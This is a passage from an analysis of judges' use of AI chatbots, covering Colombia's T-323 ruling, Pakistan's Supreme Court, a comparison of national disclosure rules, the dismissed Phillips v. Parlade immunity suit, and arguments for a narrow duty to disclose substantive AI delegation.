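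In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic child's family did not have to pay fees for his treatment. The ruling included the judge's questions to ChatGPT and its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling in judgment T-323 of 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. The court also held that judges must be open about using AI, verify what it produces, and not let it replace their own reasoning. It told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

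The court was reassured because the judge had decided before consulting the chatbot, and deciding first does protect a judge from anchoring. But the second hypothetical judge also decided first, and the chatbot's reasons then hid the judge's real ones. The Colombian ruling could be reviewed because the judge had published the exchange with the chatbot.

Pakistan's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, ruling that AI may assist judges but not replace their decisions. It also called for national guidelines. This limit seems hard to enforce, since about a fifth of the judges' prompts in the JudgeGPT logs delegated substantive work.

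UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) set out 15 principles, including transparency and human oversight. In a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued that AI must not replace human judges. Neither document binds a court or provides a way to detect breaches, so both depend on countries to write the principles into their own rules.

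The national and European rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Disclosure | Verification | Tasks it rules out or discourages | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required for high-risk tools | Tools must allow human oversight | AI making the final decision | Logs, requests for an explanation |
| US federal interim guidance | For the user to consider | Recommended | Delegating decisions | Visible errors |
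| England and Wales | Not generally required | Expected | Legal analysis, research the judge can't verify | Visible errors |
| Colombia, T-323 | Required | Required | Replacing the judge's reasoning | The judge's own disclosure |
| Pakistan's Supreme Court | Left to guidelines | Left to guidelines | Replacing the judge's decision | Visible errors |

### Suing the judge

T. Matthew Phillips, a litigant in Nevada, sought damages from a judge over a ruling that he blamed on AI. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade had denied five of his motions in a divorce case, saying they lacked a phrase the local rules require. Phillips said the motions contained the phrase, though not in capital letters. He concluded that AI had reviewed them and missed it, and that the judge hadn't looked at them herself.

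The clue is weak because an LLM would usually recognize the phrase in lower case, while a hurried clerk or a simple text search could easily miss it.

Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. Judges have immunity from such lawsuits, but Phillips argued that it didn't apply because a ruling made wholly by AI isn't a "judicial act". Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on August 12, 2026.

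Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, quotes the central passages. Immunity applies even if a judge acted in error, maliciously or in excess of authority. It has two exceptions, for acts that aren't judicial and for acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction." To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider four things:

1. whether it is a normal function of a judge
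2. whether the events took place in the judge's chambers
3. whether the dispute centered on a case before that judge
4. whether it arose from a confrontation with the judge in his or her official capacity.

Navarro wrote that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function," that the dispute centered on Phillips's own case, and that Phillips hadn't alleged that anything happened outside chambers. Phillips also cited no authority for applying the second exception.

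None of the four factors concerns how the judge reached the decision. A judge who handed a case to a chatbot therefore gets the same protection as one who studied it for a week. Navarro didn't need to decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she did.

The ruling prevents litigants only from suing the judge. Eugene Volokh notes in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) that they can still raise the objection on appeal, in a petition asking a higher court to intervene, or in disciplinary proceedings. One federal trial court can't bind others, but other courts will probably agree because the decision applies a settled test. The test also has a good justification, since many losing parties would sue judges if they could do so by alleging that the judge hadn't really thought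 about the case.

### What an appeals court can't see

The main remaining remedy is appeal, which depends on the case record. A judge's conversation with a chatbot isn't in that record unless the judge puts it there. Otherwise, the losing side has to look for signs of chatbot use in the ruling, such as an invented precedent.

Signs of AI drafting are sometimes enough to get a decision overturned, though better models will leave fewer of them. Suttle reports that courts in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be drafted largely by AI.

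How much the secrecy matters depends on the kind of mistake. American appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, so they can correct a misreading of a bail statute without knowing that it came from a chatbot. They are much more reluctant to overturn a trial judge's findings of fact or discretionary choices, largely because the trial judge saw the witnesses and weighed the evidence. That reason for deference disappears if a chatbot weighed the evidence from a one-paragraph summary, but an appeals court that doesn't know this will defer anyway.

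Most rulings also never reach a higher court, as Pakistan's low appeal rate illustrates. A defendant in jail on a minor charge may plead guilty and go home before anyone reviews the detention order. Losing parties may be less likely to appeal if a chatbot has made weak reasoning look thorough.

Disciplinary complaints have the same weakness. Phillips could at least point to a formatting dispute, but most litigants who suspect a judge of using AI would have less to point to.

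### How much should judges disclose?

If judges disclosed their use of chatbots, the parties could challenge the advice, and an appeals court could decide how much deference the ruling deserved. There are three serious objections to disclosure.

AI is now in so many tools that a general duty to disclose its use would put a standard notice in every ruling. Even judges who only read the AI summary above Google's search results would have to include one. The notice would probably have as little effect as the warnings that Wisconsin requires with COMPAS risk scores.

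Another objection is that judges need privacy to think. They can try out a bad argument on a clerk without the parties hearing of it, and they might stop testing their views on a chatbot if every exchange became public.

The third concerns incentives. Using AI can attract blame, so a disclosure rule costs honest judges something and costs the others nothing.

A narrower disclosure duty would answer the first objection and much of the second. Judges would have to put their questions and the chatbot's answers in the case file only when they delegated something substantive, such as asking who should win. Spelling corrections and keyword searches would stay private. This roughly follows the EU's examples, which distinguish such tasks from drafting a judgment. Judge Newsom in Atlanta and the judge in Cartagena published their exchanges voluntarily, so the burden is manageable in at least a few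 cases.

The incentive problem is harder to solve, because a court has no logs from a judge's private account. New York's policy covers judges' personal phones when used for official work, but it gives the court no way to see what a judge typed into one.
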